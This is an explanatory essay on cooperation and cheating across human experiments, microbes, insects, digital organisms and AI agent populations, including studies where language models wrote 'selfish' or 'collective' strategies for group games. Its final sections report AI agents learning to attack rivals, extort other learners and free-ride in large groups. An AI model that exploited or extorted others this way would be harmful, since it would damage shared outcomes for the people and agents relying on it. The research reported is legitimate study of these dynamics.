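If concern for others drives cooperation in repeated games, people who are generous elsewhere should cooperate more. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area. The participants played repeated donation games in which cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. Thirty units were worth a dollar. The probability of another round, w, was 7/8.

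The computer also reversed one move in eight at random, and players couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Without these errors, tit-for-tat could have sustained cooperation even at the smallest benefit, since 7/8 is above 2/3. The errors made constant defection the only equilibrium at that benefit, but the three larger benefits still allowed some cooperation.

Afterwards each player received $6 to divide with a stranger whom the experimenters would recruit later. A selfish person would keep all of it, but 45% of players gave something away, and the average gift was $1.07.

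People who gave money away cooperated roughly 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing when constant defection was the only equilibrium. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, the difference was about 4 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. In that case, people who gave nothing seemed slightly less likely than givers to defect constantly, though this evidence was weak. Most players also said their cooperation was motivated more by earning points in the long run than by helping the other person, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting anyone.

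The evidence on the smallest benefit comes from only three sessions, and generosity predicted players' opening moves in those sessions only after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. Still, self-interest does not easily explain the results, because players opened with cooperation 54% of the time in their last four games, and a selfish player who understood the game would not have cooperated at all. When the benefit was larger, players opened with cooperation 75–79% of the time.

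Generosity therefore doesn't seem necessary for cooperation when selfish players have reason to cooperate. It could still have motivated some of the people who cooperated in those conditions, since generous and selfish players would make the same moves.

### What intelligence changes

Some people may find it easier than others to work out when cooperation benefits them. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) sorted people into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores but otherwise similar characteristics. The members of each group then played a series of repeated games with one another. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose almost to 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others.

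Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the gap appeared when w was high but not in sessions with a lower w, so the higher-scoring players were not simply kinder. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a later version of the work, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) report that intelligence has a strong effect where players have to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss. Intelligent players may be better at noticing that exploiting a reciprocator loses more over a long relationship than it gains in the first round.

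Players in these experiments didn't know which round would be the last, so intelligence couldn't undermine cooperation by letting them reason backwards from it.

It is less clear what happens when people of different abilities meet. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. It also made coordination harder in a game where both players want to agree on an outcome but each prefers a different one. When the payoffs were not very unequal, higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

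In theory, agents have reasons to cooperate when they can see each other's motives. In these experiments, people saw each other's abilities instead, which made them more suspicious or more demanding. When Dal Bó and Fréchette wrote their survey, there were few studies of how intelligence affects cooperation, and they found no robust evidence of a systematic effect.

### Punishing at a loss

In a group, a person can respond to a free rider only by withholding contributions, which harms everyone, unless the rules allow punishment of individuals. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played a game with and without this option. In each round, four players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained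 0.6.

In the rounds with punishment, players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and further points cost more. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three then assigns the free rider one point, the free rider's earnings fall to 30.8, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing everything.

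Everyone played ten rounds under each rule and knew when the rounds would end. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while in other sessions the computer reshuffled 24 players into new groups after every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
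| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

If all the players had been selfish and had known that the others were too, the option to punish would have made no difference, because they would have reasoned backwards from the last round and never punished or contributed. But in the fixed groups, when punishment was possible, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. Players who had contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points.

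A selfish player might still have punished a free rider in the hope of reforming them. In a fixed group, a free rider who switched from contributing nothing to contributing everything would bring each of the others 8 more tokens per round. In the reshuffled sessions, a punisher had a 3 in 23 chance of meeting the same person in any later round, so complete reform would still bring the punisher about 1 more token per round on average. That would repay the cost of a single punishment point almost at once.

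A later experiment by Fehr and Gächter, with six rounds under each rule, removed this possibility. As Sigmund (2007) explains, players knew they would never meet anyone twice, so a punisher could not benefit from a reformed free rider's later contributions. Contributions still fell without punishment and rose quickly with it.

People who punish under these conditions are not selfish, because they give up money they can't recover, but they need not be selfless either. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made contributors angry, and angrier the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. Someone who pays to satisfy that anger doesn't value anyone's payoff for its own sake. Anger could make a threat to punish believable, just as a tendency to feel guilty makes a trader's promise believable.

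Selfish members of a group can cooperate too, as long as they expect free riding to anger others into punishing them. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation when punishment is available. Without punishment, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating.

### Kindness or confusion?

Even without punishment, people contribute a lot at the start of public goods games. Fehr and Gächter cite a review of 12 such experiments in which average contributions started at 40–60% of what players had, but in the last round 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

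One explanation for the decline in contributions is that many people are conditional cooperators who prefer to give a little less than others do. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to this preference. For example, if everybody gives 80% of the previous round's average, contributions that start at 10 tokens will fall to about 1.3 by the tenth round, even though nobody in the group is a determined free rider.

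The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue instead that many people contribute because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn what earns them more. In an experiment they published in 2013, some people put money into a "black box" that returned varying amounts, without knowing they were playing with others. They contributed about as much as people who knew. Players contributed less when they were shown more clearly how their contributions benefited others, which is hard to explain if they were motivated by concern for others.

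Burton-Chellew, West and Claire El Mouden later had people play against computers. Many players contributed more when the computers did, as conditional cooperators do with people, even though the computers could not benefit from the money. Players who misunderstood the game contributed more than those who understood it.

In 2021 Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published public goods games. Contributions fell faster in games where players' own choices had more influence on their payoffs, which made it easier for them to notice that contributing cost them money. This would be expected if players learned from their payoffs.

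Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, accepts that models of error may fit some cases of declining contributions and models of social preferences may fit others. But confusion does not easily explain several other results. Dividing $6 with a stranger is hard to misunderstand, yet nearly half of Dreber and colleagues' players gave something away. Players who punish people they will never meet again can see exactly what it costs them. In the experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed, people responded differently once they knew that their partner was a computer.

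Confusion probably explains much of what beginners contribute. This fits the estimates for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which beginners cooperate about half the time at w = 0.105 and mostly stop with practice. But people can also learn to cooperate, as they did in the higher-scoring groups.

Both explanations predict that cooperation without enforcement will decay. If Fischbacher and Gächter are right, unselfish motives are not enough to prevent this, because even people who are willing to give up money for the group base their contributions on what others give, and give slightly less.

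### Choosing to live under sanctions

Fehr and Gächter imposed the option to punish, but people outside the laboratory can often choose which rules to live under. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied this choice in 2006 with 84 people in seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then played a public goods game with others who had made the same choice. Each player had 20 tokens, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally.

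Every player then received another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In a group of 12 full contributors, someone who stopped contributing would gain about 17 tokens. Three members could cancel that gain by spending 2 tokens each.

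In the original experiment, 37% of participants chose sanctions in the first round and 93% did in the last. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly in seven European laboratories, with 1,008 people in all (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table shows last-round results for the original and four of the replications. Everyone earns 40 if nobody contributes or uses sanctions, and 52 if everybody contributes everything.

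| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions / without | Earnings with sanctions / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Warsaw and Oxford did not, because the difference in earnings there could have been due to chance, and in Oxford too few people had chosen sanctions.

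Most of those who moved could have been selfish, because once the group with sanctions was working, a selfish person earned more by joining it and contributing than by staying outside. The people who started the group are harder to explain, because before the fifth round of the original experiment its members earned an average of 36.7 tokens per round, compared with 42.6 in the other group. They may have cared about cooperation, wanted to punish free riders, or expected to be better off later, which they were.

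Only about 22% of high contributors in the original study punished low contributors, and the figure ranged from 16% to 30% in the replications. The remaining high contributors were second-order free riders, who contributed but left the punishing to others. Cooperation lasted for 30 rounds despite them, but in theory their advantage over punishers can be so small that they would take far longer to undermine cooperation in a group.

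### The same game in sixteen cities

Sanctions are much less effective where people use them against contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The payoffs were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, except that each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target.

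In every city, some people punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, but in some cities people punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
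| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. The more a city's students punished contributors, the less they contributed when punishment was possible (correlation −0.90). Contributions without punishment poorly predicted contributions with it. For example, Melbourne's students contributed less than any other city's at first, but nearly three times as much once they could punish each other.

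Revenge seems to be part of the reason. People who had received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing contributors in the next, perhaps because they guessed that contributors had punished them. Since players couldn't see who had punished them, they could easily take revenge on the wrong person. Students also punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging easier to justify. There were only 16 groups of students, so it is hard to know which of the many differences between these countries mattered.

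Outcomes depend on the rules of the game as well as on the players. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with about 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% increase to a 44% decrease, depending on the version. Whether players could communicate was the strongest predictor of whether earnings rose or fell. Where they fell, the losses from punishment exceeded the gains from higher contributions.

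Herrmann and colleagues gave students in every city the same instructions and incentives, so the differences came from what the students brought with them. Every experiment in this section is limited because people arrive with evolved dispositions and with habits learned from parents, schools and courts. An experimenter can hide identities, replace partners with computers or make kindness expensive, but can't recruit a population known to have no concern for others.

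Selfless players could therefore be causing some of the cooperation even where self-interest would be enough. A few people who start by cooperating out of kindness might teach selfish partners that cooperating earns them more, and the selfish partners would then keep cooperating for their own benefit. Letting only those who gave away none of their $6 play with each other might not exclude such kind people, because someone who gives nothing to an anonymous stranger may still care a great deal about a partner who has just cooperated ten times in a row.

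Players also don't reproduce during a two-hour session. They change their behaviour by learning, but they keep the motives they came with, even if those motives lose them money. The experiments can show which motives sustain cooperation for 10 or 30 rounds, but not whether those motives would survive natural selection. If kind or angry people left slightly fewer descendants, a population might take many generations to lose them.

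## Cheats among living and digital organisms

Bacteria, yeast and short computer programs have no motives, so if cooperation lasts among them, hidden kindness can't be the reason, though it might be in experiments with people. They also reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch selection over dozens or hundreds of generations. Biologists call the free riders among them cheats, without implying intent.

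### Bacteria that share iron

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* needs iron, but most of the iron around it is in a form that cells can't absorb. It therefore releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron and that both the producer and neighbouring cells can then take up. Mutants that make no siderophores outgrow normal cells when iron is plentiful, because they don't use resources to make them. When iron is scarce, the mutants grow much better with producers around than without them.

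In 2004, biologists in Edinburgh and Bath tested how relatedness affects these cheats. Each population lived in 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of producers and cheats. In some populations, a single clone founded each tube, so producers helped only other producers. In the rest, two clones founded each tube, so cheats often had producers to exploit.

The biologists also varied how the tubes competed. After about seven generations, they either drew the next founders from a mixture of all the tubes, so that productive tubes contributed more, or took equal numbers from every tube. They did this six times.

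Producers became more common in only one of the four combinations, where a single clone founded each tube and productive tubes contributed more. Cheats spread in two of the other three, and neither type clearly gained in the third. Relatedness alone didn't make producers more common, because growing well doesn't help a tube full of producers if every tube contributes equally. The same thing happened in the theory of group selection to the groups with room for only 100 agents.

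How much an organism loses by cooperating also depends on what else is scarce. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that cheats spread to high frequency when a shortage of carbon limited growth, but not when a shortage of phosphorus did. Cells build siderophores from carbon and nitrogen, so making them slows growth only if one of these is in short supply.

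Cheats are common outside the laboratory too. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) found that many soil and pond communities contain bacteria that make little or no siderophore. These bacteria have genes for several receptors, each of which fits only certain siderophores. Producers make different siderophores, which protects some of them from cheats that lack the matching receptors.

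### Yeast with and without cheats

Yeast can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that breaks it into simpler sugars. The producer keeps about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment in which Jeff Gore and colleagues let producers compete with cheats that make no invertase. In most cases the two coexisted.

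This is the snowdrift equilibrium in living cells. When producers are rare, sugar is scarce and the 1% they keep gives them an advantage. Cheats do better when producers are common, because sugar is plentiful and cheats don't make the enzyme. Cooperation can therefore last without close relatives staying together. It also spreads when cells keep more of the sugar, according to *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*.

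Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested how well such mixtures withstand a crisis. They normally diluted each culture 667-fold every day and let it grow back. Once the populations had stabilized, they diluted some much more.

| | Producers only | Producers and cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per microlitre before the crisis | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Producers among them | 59,600 | about 5,000 |
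| Survived a single 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Survived a sudden, lasting rise to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Survived the same rise in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The mixed populations were only 3% smaller than the pure ones, but fewer than one in eleven of their cells made the enzyme. A 32,000-fold dilution left about 1.9 producers per microlitre in a pure population but only 0.16 in a mixed one, which was too few to make enough sugar for the mixed population to recover. Cheats can therefore do little visible harm until conditions suddenly worsen.

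Populations that fell below the survival threshold died out even as producers outcompeted cheats and became a larger share of the population. Testing for resistance to invasion would not reveal this danger, because it compares only how well different types do.

Cheats can sometimes increase a population's output. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, reports that about a tenth of yeast strains make no invertase, and that a mixed population of producers and cheats can grow larger than one of producers alone.

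A population collapse caused by cheats can even help cooperation recover, if the population is divided in space. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) found this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, using bacteria engineered to share a substance they need to survive a lethal stress. Chance probably explains part of this, because when few cells start a new patch, they may all happen to be cooperators. If half the survivors are cheats, only about one patch in a million will contain no cheats when 20 cells start each patch, compared with a quarter of patches when two cells do.

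### Cheating to become a spore

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound. A small minority become hardy spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants form few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. In 2000 researchers reported such cheats among lines that had evolved for 1,000 generations without needing to form mounds.

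These cheats can do much more damage than the yeast cheats. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, they have repeatedly spread fast in the laboratory, sometimes causing populations to crash or go extinct. A population with too few normal cells makes too few spores to survive starvation.

But cheats can exploit only some neighbours. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) studied mutants that lack a signal that cells need to form spores (*Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*). The signal travels only a short distance, and the mutants can cheat only if they start out mixed with enough normal cells. Strains that evolved separately from a cheat's ancestors can also resist it (*Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*).

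Resistance can evolve in the laboratory too. In a 2011 experiment, populations that evolved alongside a cheat at first lost to it but later outcompeted it. They also suppressed cheats they had never met, and protected their own ancestor from a cheat when all three grew together. Suppressing cheats benefited the suppressors themselves, as in theories of selfish enforcement. But they made fewer spores when no cheat was present, and they had also gained the ability to cheat on the ancestor they protected.

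### Insects that eat each other's eggs

In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can have sons without mating. In most species, though, the queen lays most or all of the colony's eggs. Other workers sometimes attack a worker whose ovaries are active, or eat its eggs, behaviour that biologists call worker policing.

Whether policing helps a worker spread its genes depends partly on how many males the queen has mated with. The table shows a worker's relatedness to three kinds of male, assuming the queen's mates father equal numbers of workers.

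| Relatedness of a worker to | Queen mated once | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker is more closely related to its own sons than to those of the queen or other workers. If the queen has mated more than twice, the worker is also more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Selection can then favour workers that lay eggs and eat those of other workers. These workers resemble Kant's devils, who each want a general law but want to be exempt from it themselves.

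*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts two explanations for why policing evolves. One is relatedness, and the other is that egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive. Relatedness alone would not lead workers to police when the queen has mated only once. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects (2004)*, a summary of that research, reports that workers police to increase colony efficiency and not purely because of relatedness.

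Bumblebees also suggest that relatedness alone doesn't determine whether the queen or the workers produce most of the males. Their colonies typically have one queen that has mated once. In *Bombus terrestris*, the queen still produces most of the males, though late in the season workers fight her, eat eggs and sometimes kill her. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* found that workers produce most of the males in that species.

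Egg-eating isn't always evidence of policing either. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* destroy eggs laid by other workers, but workers are very unlikely to lay any while the colony has a fertile queen. Even without one, established workers took about 60 days to start laying. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* therefore suggests that they may simply destroy any egg that seems unfamiliar.

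Policing can keep order among individuals that have no concern for others, and a worker that eats an egg may lose nothing by it. But insect colonies are families, so even a worker that gives up reproducing helps raise relatives. Kinship already provides most of the incentive to cooperate, and policing only has to provide the rest. It would have to provide more among unrelated individuals.

### Cancer and the defences against it

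The cells of an animal's body are even more closely related than the insects in a colony, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but it helps sperm or eggs carry copies of its genes into the next generation. As cells divide, however, some acquire mutations that make them multiply in ways that harm the body.

*Principles of cooperation across systems* draws on *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) to describe five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells undermine. Normal cells limit their own division, die when they should, divide labour, share resources and maintain their surroundings. The first two also protect against cancer, because a damaged cell normally stops dividing or kills itself. A mutant therefore usually has to disable several safeguards before it can spread. Immune cells destroy some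 of the mutants that get past these safeguards.

A further defence is that each new body starts from a single cell. Cancer cells almost always die with the body they arise in, apart from rare contagious tumours such as those of Tasmanian devils. Cheats must therefore arise anew in each body, and bodies that suppress them well tend to leave more offspring. Restoring a saved state would similarly rid Shulman's clans of copies of cheats that had arisen since the save.

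Cancer cells may also cooperate with each other, for example by releasing substances that promote growth or attract blood vessels. According to *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, other cancer cells could in theory cheat on these cooperators, and cooperation within the tumour would break down.

### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. He wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long, and let its descendants mutate. Programs couldn't overwrite each other, but they could read and run each other's code.

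A single flipped bit could turn this ancestor's descendants into parasites. The mutation changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions. It copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine but could still reproduce by running a neighbour's.

When conditions favoured small programs, these parasites outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. Many parasites then failed to find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions later evaded it.

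Other hosts evolved a counterattack. When a parasite ran their copying routine, the routine kept control and made the parasite copy the host's code from then on. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction. Shorter programs of 61 instructions evolved in the resulting population of close relatives. They could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each needed a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between them and seizing control as it passed.

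Tierra shows how readily cheats and defences evolve, but it is weaker evidence about costly cooperation. A host lost nothing directly when a parasite ran its code, though the two competed for space. Ray also didn't vary relatedness or the cost of helping, so these runs can't separate their effects.

### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, controlled relatedness and how much a robot gave up by helping. They simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the credit for an item or give it to the other seven. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in a simple neural network. Robots with more credit were more likely to pass on their genes.

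Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, and rare whenever it was lower. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their items on average, but populations diverged widely in how much they shared. The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects and genes altered each other's effects.

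The experiment didn't test the cases in which Hamilton's rule is most controversial. The disputes van Veelen describes arise when benefits don't simply add up, but here each shared item brought the group the same benefit however many others the robots shared. The robots also couldn't remember past encounters, so they couldn't reciprocate.

Robots without memory may even learn to avoid accidentally helping their partners. In a similar simulation, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found that robots often helped each other when paired with clones, but helped unrelated partners less often than they would have by chance.

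### Programs that steal energy

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, but self-copying programs can also arise from random code. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and shared a stretch of memory with a partner. Running an instruction used one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster. To reproduce, a program had to overwrite its partner with its own code.

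One instruction stole energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it. Suppose a program needs 11 units to copy itself and a theft removes 10 from the partner. Two programs that don't steal gain 13 units each per round, and two thieves gain 11 each. A thief paired with a program that doesn't steal gains 21 and leaves its partner with 3. A program that refrains from theft therefore gives up 8 units and saves its partner 10, as in a donation game with c = 8 and b = 10. If programs are paired at random, thieves should take over.

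Stealing stayed rare in several versions of the experiment, even though partners met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to investigate why and found that the outcome depended on the order of events. Thieves took over if the energy agents had after an encounter determined which of them reproduced. When their energy before the encounter determined it, honest agents took over, because the stolen energy came too late to help the thieves reproduce.

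In a third version, the winner copied itself onto its partner before they interacted, so thieves interacted only with thieves and honest agents only with honest ones. Although the agents had met at random, this is perfect assortment, so it isn't an exception to Hamilton's rule.

Jha and colleagues argue that programs that steal too much starve their pair of energy before they can copy themselves, but the evidence is mixed. Without mutation, thieves became less common when each theft took 32 units instead of 16. But in another test, which made stealing easier to evolve, thieves averaged 7.5% of the population when each theft took 24 units and 30% when it took 64.

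Honest programs in this experiment are also cooperative only in a narrow sense. They leave their partner's energy alone but still reproduce by erasing its code, so the experiment shows restrained competition, not peaceful coexistence. When some programs received much more energy than others, populations in which programs met random partners ended up with little energy and simple code. Populations in which programs met only their four neighbours on a grid did much better.

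In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found that copying and the ability to solve arithmetic problems can evolve together from random programs. Avida, a system from the 1990s, had already rewarded programs for solving logic problems. Jha and colleagues turned such rewards into a second dilemma. Two programs that solved a joint problem earned 6 each, and two that solved separate problems earned 5 each. If only one worked on the joint problem, it earned 2 and its partner earned 7. The programs increasingly solved the joint problem, and did so more often when they met only neighbours.

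### Without foresight

Cheats appear repeatedly among cells, insects and programs. They usually spread until they run short of cooperators to exploit, until cooperators interact mostly with each other, or until others suppress them. Sometimes nothing stops them in time, and the whole population dies. None of this requires a motive. The cooperation that most reduces the cooperator's own chances of surviving and reproducing occurs mostly among close relatives.

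An intelligent cheat, unlike a yeast cheat, could anticipate a severe dilution and start making the enzyme beforehand, although it might still prefer to leave that to others. Intelligent cheats could also seek out cooperators, whereas the *Pseudomonas* cheats had to stay in the tubes researchers put them in. Producers did well partly because some of those tubes contained no cheats.

The bacteria also could not change the rules, because the researchers decided whether productive tubes would contribute more to the next generation. Intelligent producers would have had reason to demand that productive tubes contribute more, while intelligent cheats would have had reason to demand that every tube contribute equally.

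## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Unlike bacteria, AI agents can plan ahead. Experimenters can also copy them exactly, tell them what to aim for and run the same population hundreds of times.

Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring it reward. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a game where each could briefly knock the other out with a beam. The scarcer the apples, the more the agents learned to use the beam. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues used a group game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. Ordinary agents mostly left the cleaning to others and ended up with few apples. Agents did much better with a form of inequity aversion that took away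 reward for having more than the others.

In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues used selection to shape such extra rewards instead of writing them by hand. Cooperation evolved if cooperative agents tended to meet each other, or if all the agents in a group shared the same evolved rewards. It did not evolve when each agent had its own rewards and groups formed at random, which is what the theory of assortment predicts.

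Learning-aware agents can cooperate without these additions. They take into account that their partner is also learning, and choose actions partly for what they will teach it. Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed in 2018 that two such agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues got purely selfish learning-aware agents to cooperate in harder games, including a small version of Cleanup. These agents learn to extort ordinary learners, but when two of them meet, each gains by giving in to the other's pressure, so they end up cooperating. In 2026 several of the same researchers reported similar results for agents that had simply trained with many kinds of partner. These results support the suspicion that the selfish learners in the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues failed because they were short-sighted.

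### 512 users and three games

Language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can play a game after reading its rules. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for three group games. Half the prompts asked for a "selfish" strategy (or a near-synonym such as "opportunistic") and half for a "collective" one (or a near-synonym such as "altruistic"). The models described each strategy in words, then turned it into a short program, producing 9,216 programs in total.

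Every game lasted 20 rounds.

- In the public goods game, players could keep 1 unit or put it into a pot, which the game doubled and split equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone received 2 units if at least half the group gave up 1 unit each. If fewer did, their contributions were wasted.
- In the common resource game, players took a small or a large share of a stock that regrew between rounds. If everyone took a large share in the first round, nothing was left to regrow.

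Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude, selfish or collective. In each generation, every user's program played several games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if they had earned more. Users could not copy the program, because real users would rarely know what code their assistant runs. Occasionally a user switched at random.

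The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% for the highest.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

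In the public goods game, players earn 2 per round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, so a welfare of 4% means they averaged 1.04. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better, since a group of 64 would score 24% if nobody contributed. That score is above 0% because the worst outcome in this game is to fall just short of the threshold.

GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did best in the large groups, reaching 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. In the public goods game, its most typical selfish program starts by defecting and contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row, so nobody ever contributes if the whole group uses it.

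### Why small groups did better

A player who puts one unit into the public pot gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. In the resource game, one greedy player in a group of four lowers the next round's stock by about 16%, while one in a group of 64 lowers it by less than 1%. Free riders in large groups therefore gain more and do less visible damage.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also helped. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, and such groups may earn enough to be copied. Random groups of 64 will almost never be entirely collective. But random grouping can't be the whole explanation. Relatedness (r) in random groups of four is 1/4, so by Hamilton's rule, unconditional contributors should still lose when the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1. Welfare also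 hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out luck in grouping. Conditional strategies probably matter more. In a group of four, each player has only three others to respond to, so one player's contribution can lead the others to contribute in the next round.

Selection was also weak. A user with the lowest possible earnings would copy one with the highest only 73% of the time, compared with 50% if their earnings were equal. Without any selection, half the users would be collective, so the 40% share in the public goods game means selection worked against collective users even in groups of four. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the share fell to 18%.

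In the resource game with groups of four, stronger selection cut the share of collective users from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and in small groups they limited their use of the resource enough to preserve it. This is the study's best evidence that cooperation can last without a collective attitude.

Players learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. They couldn't punish a free rider, exclude it, warn others about it or choose different partners. Their only possible response was to stop cooperating. Willis and colleagues justify this design with the example of AI assistants that share an online service without knowing each other. In theory, selfish agents have the least reason to cooperate in this setting, so the results for groups of 64 don't apply to agents that can identify each other.

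### Why pairs did better still

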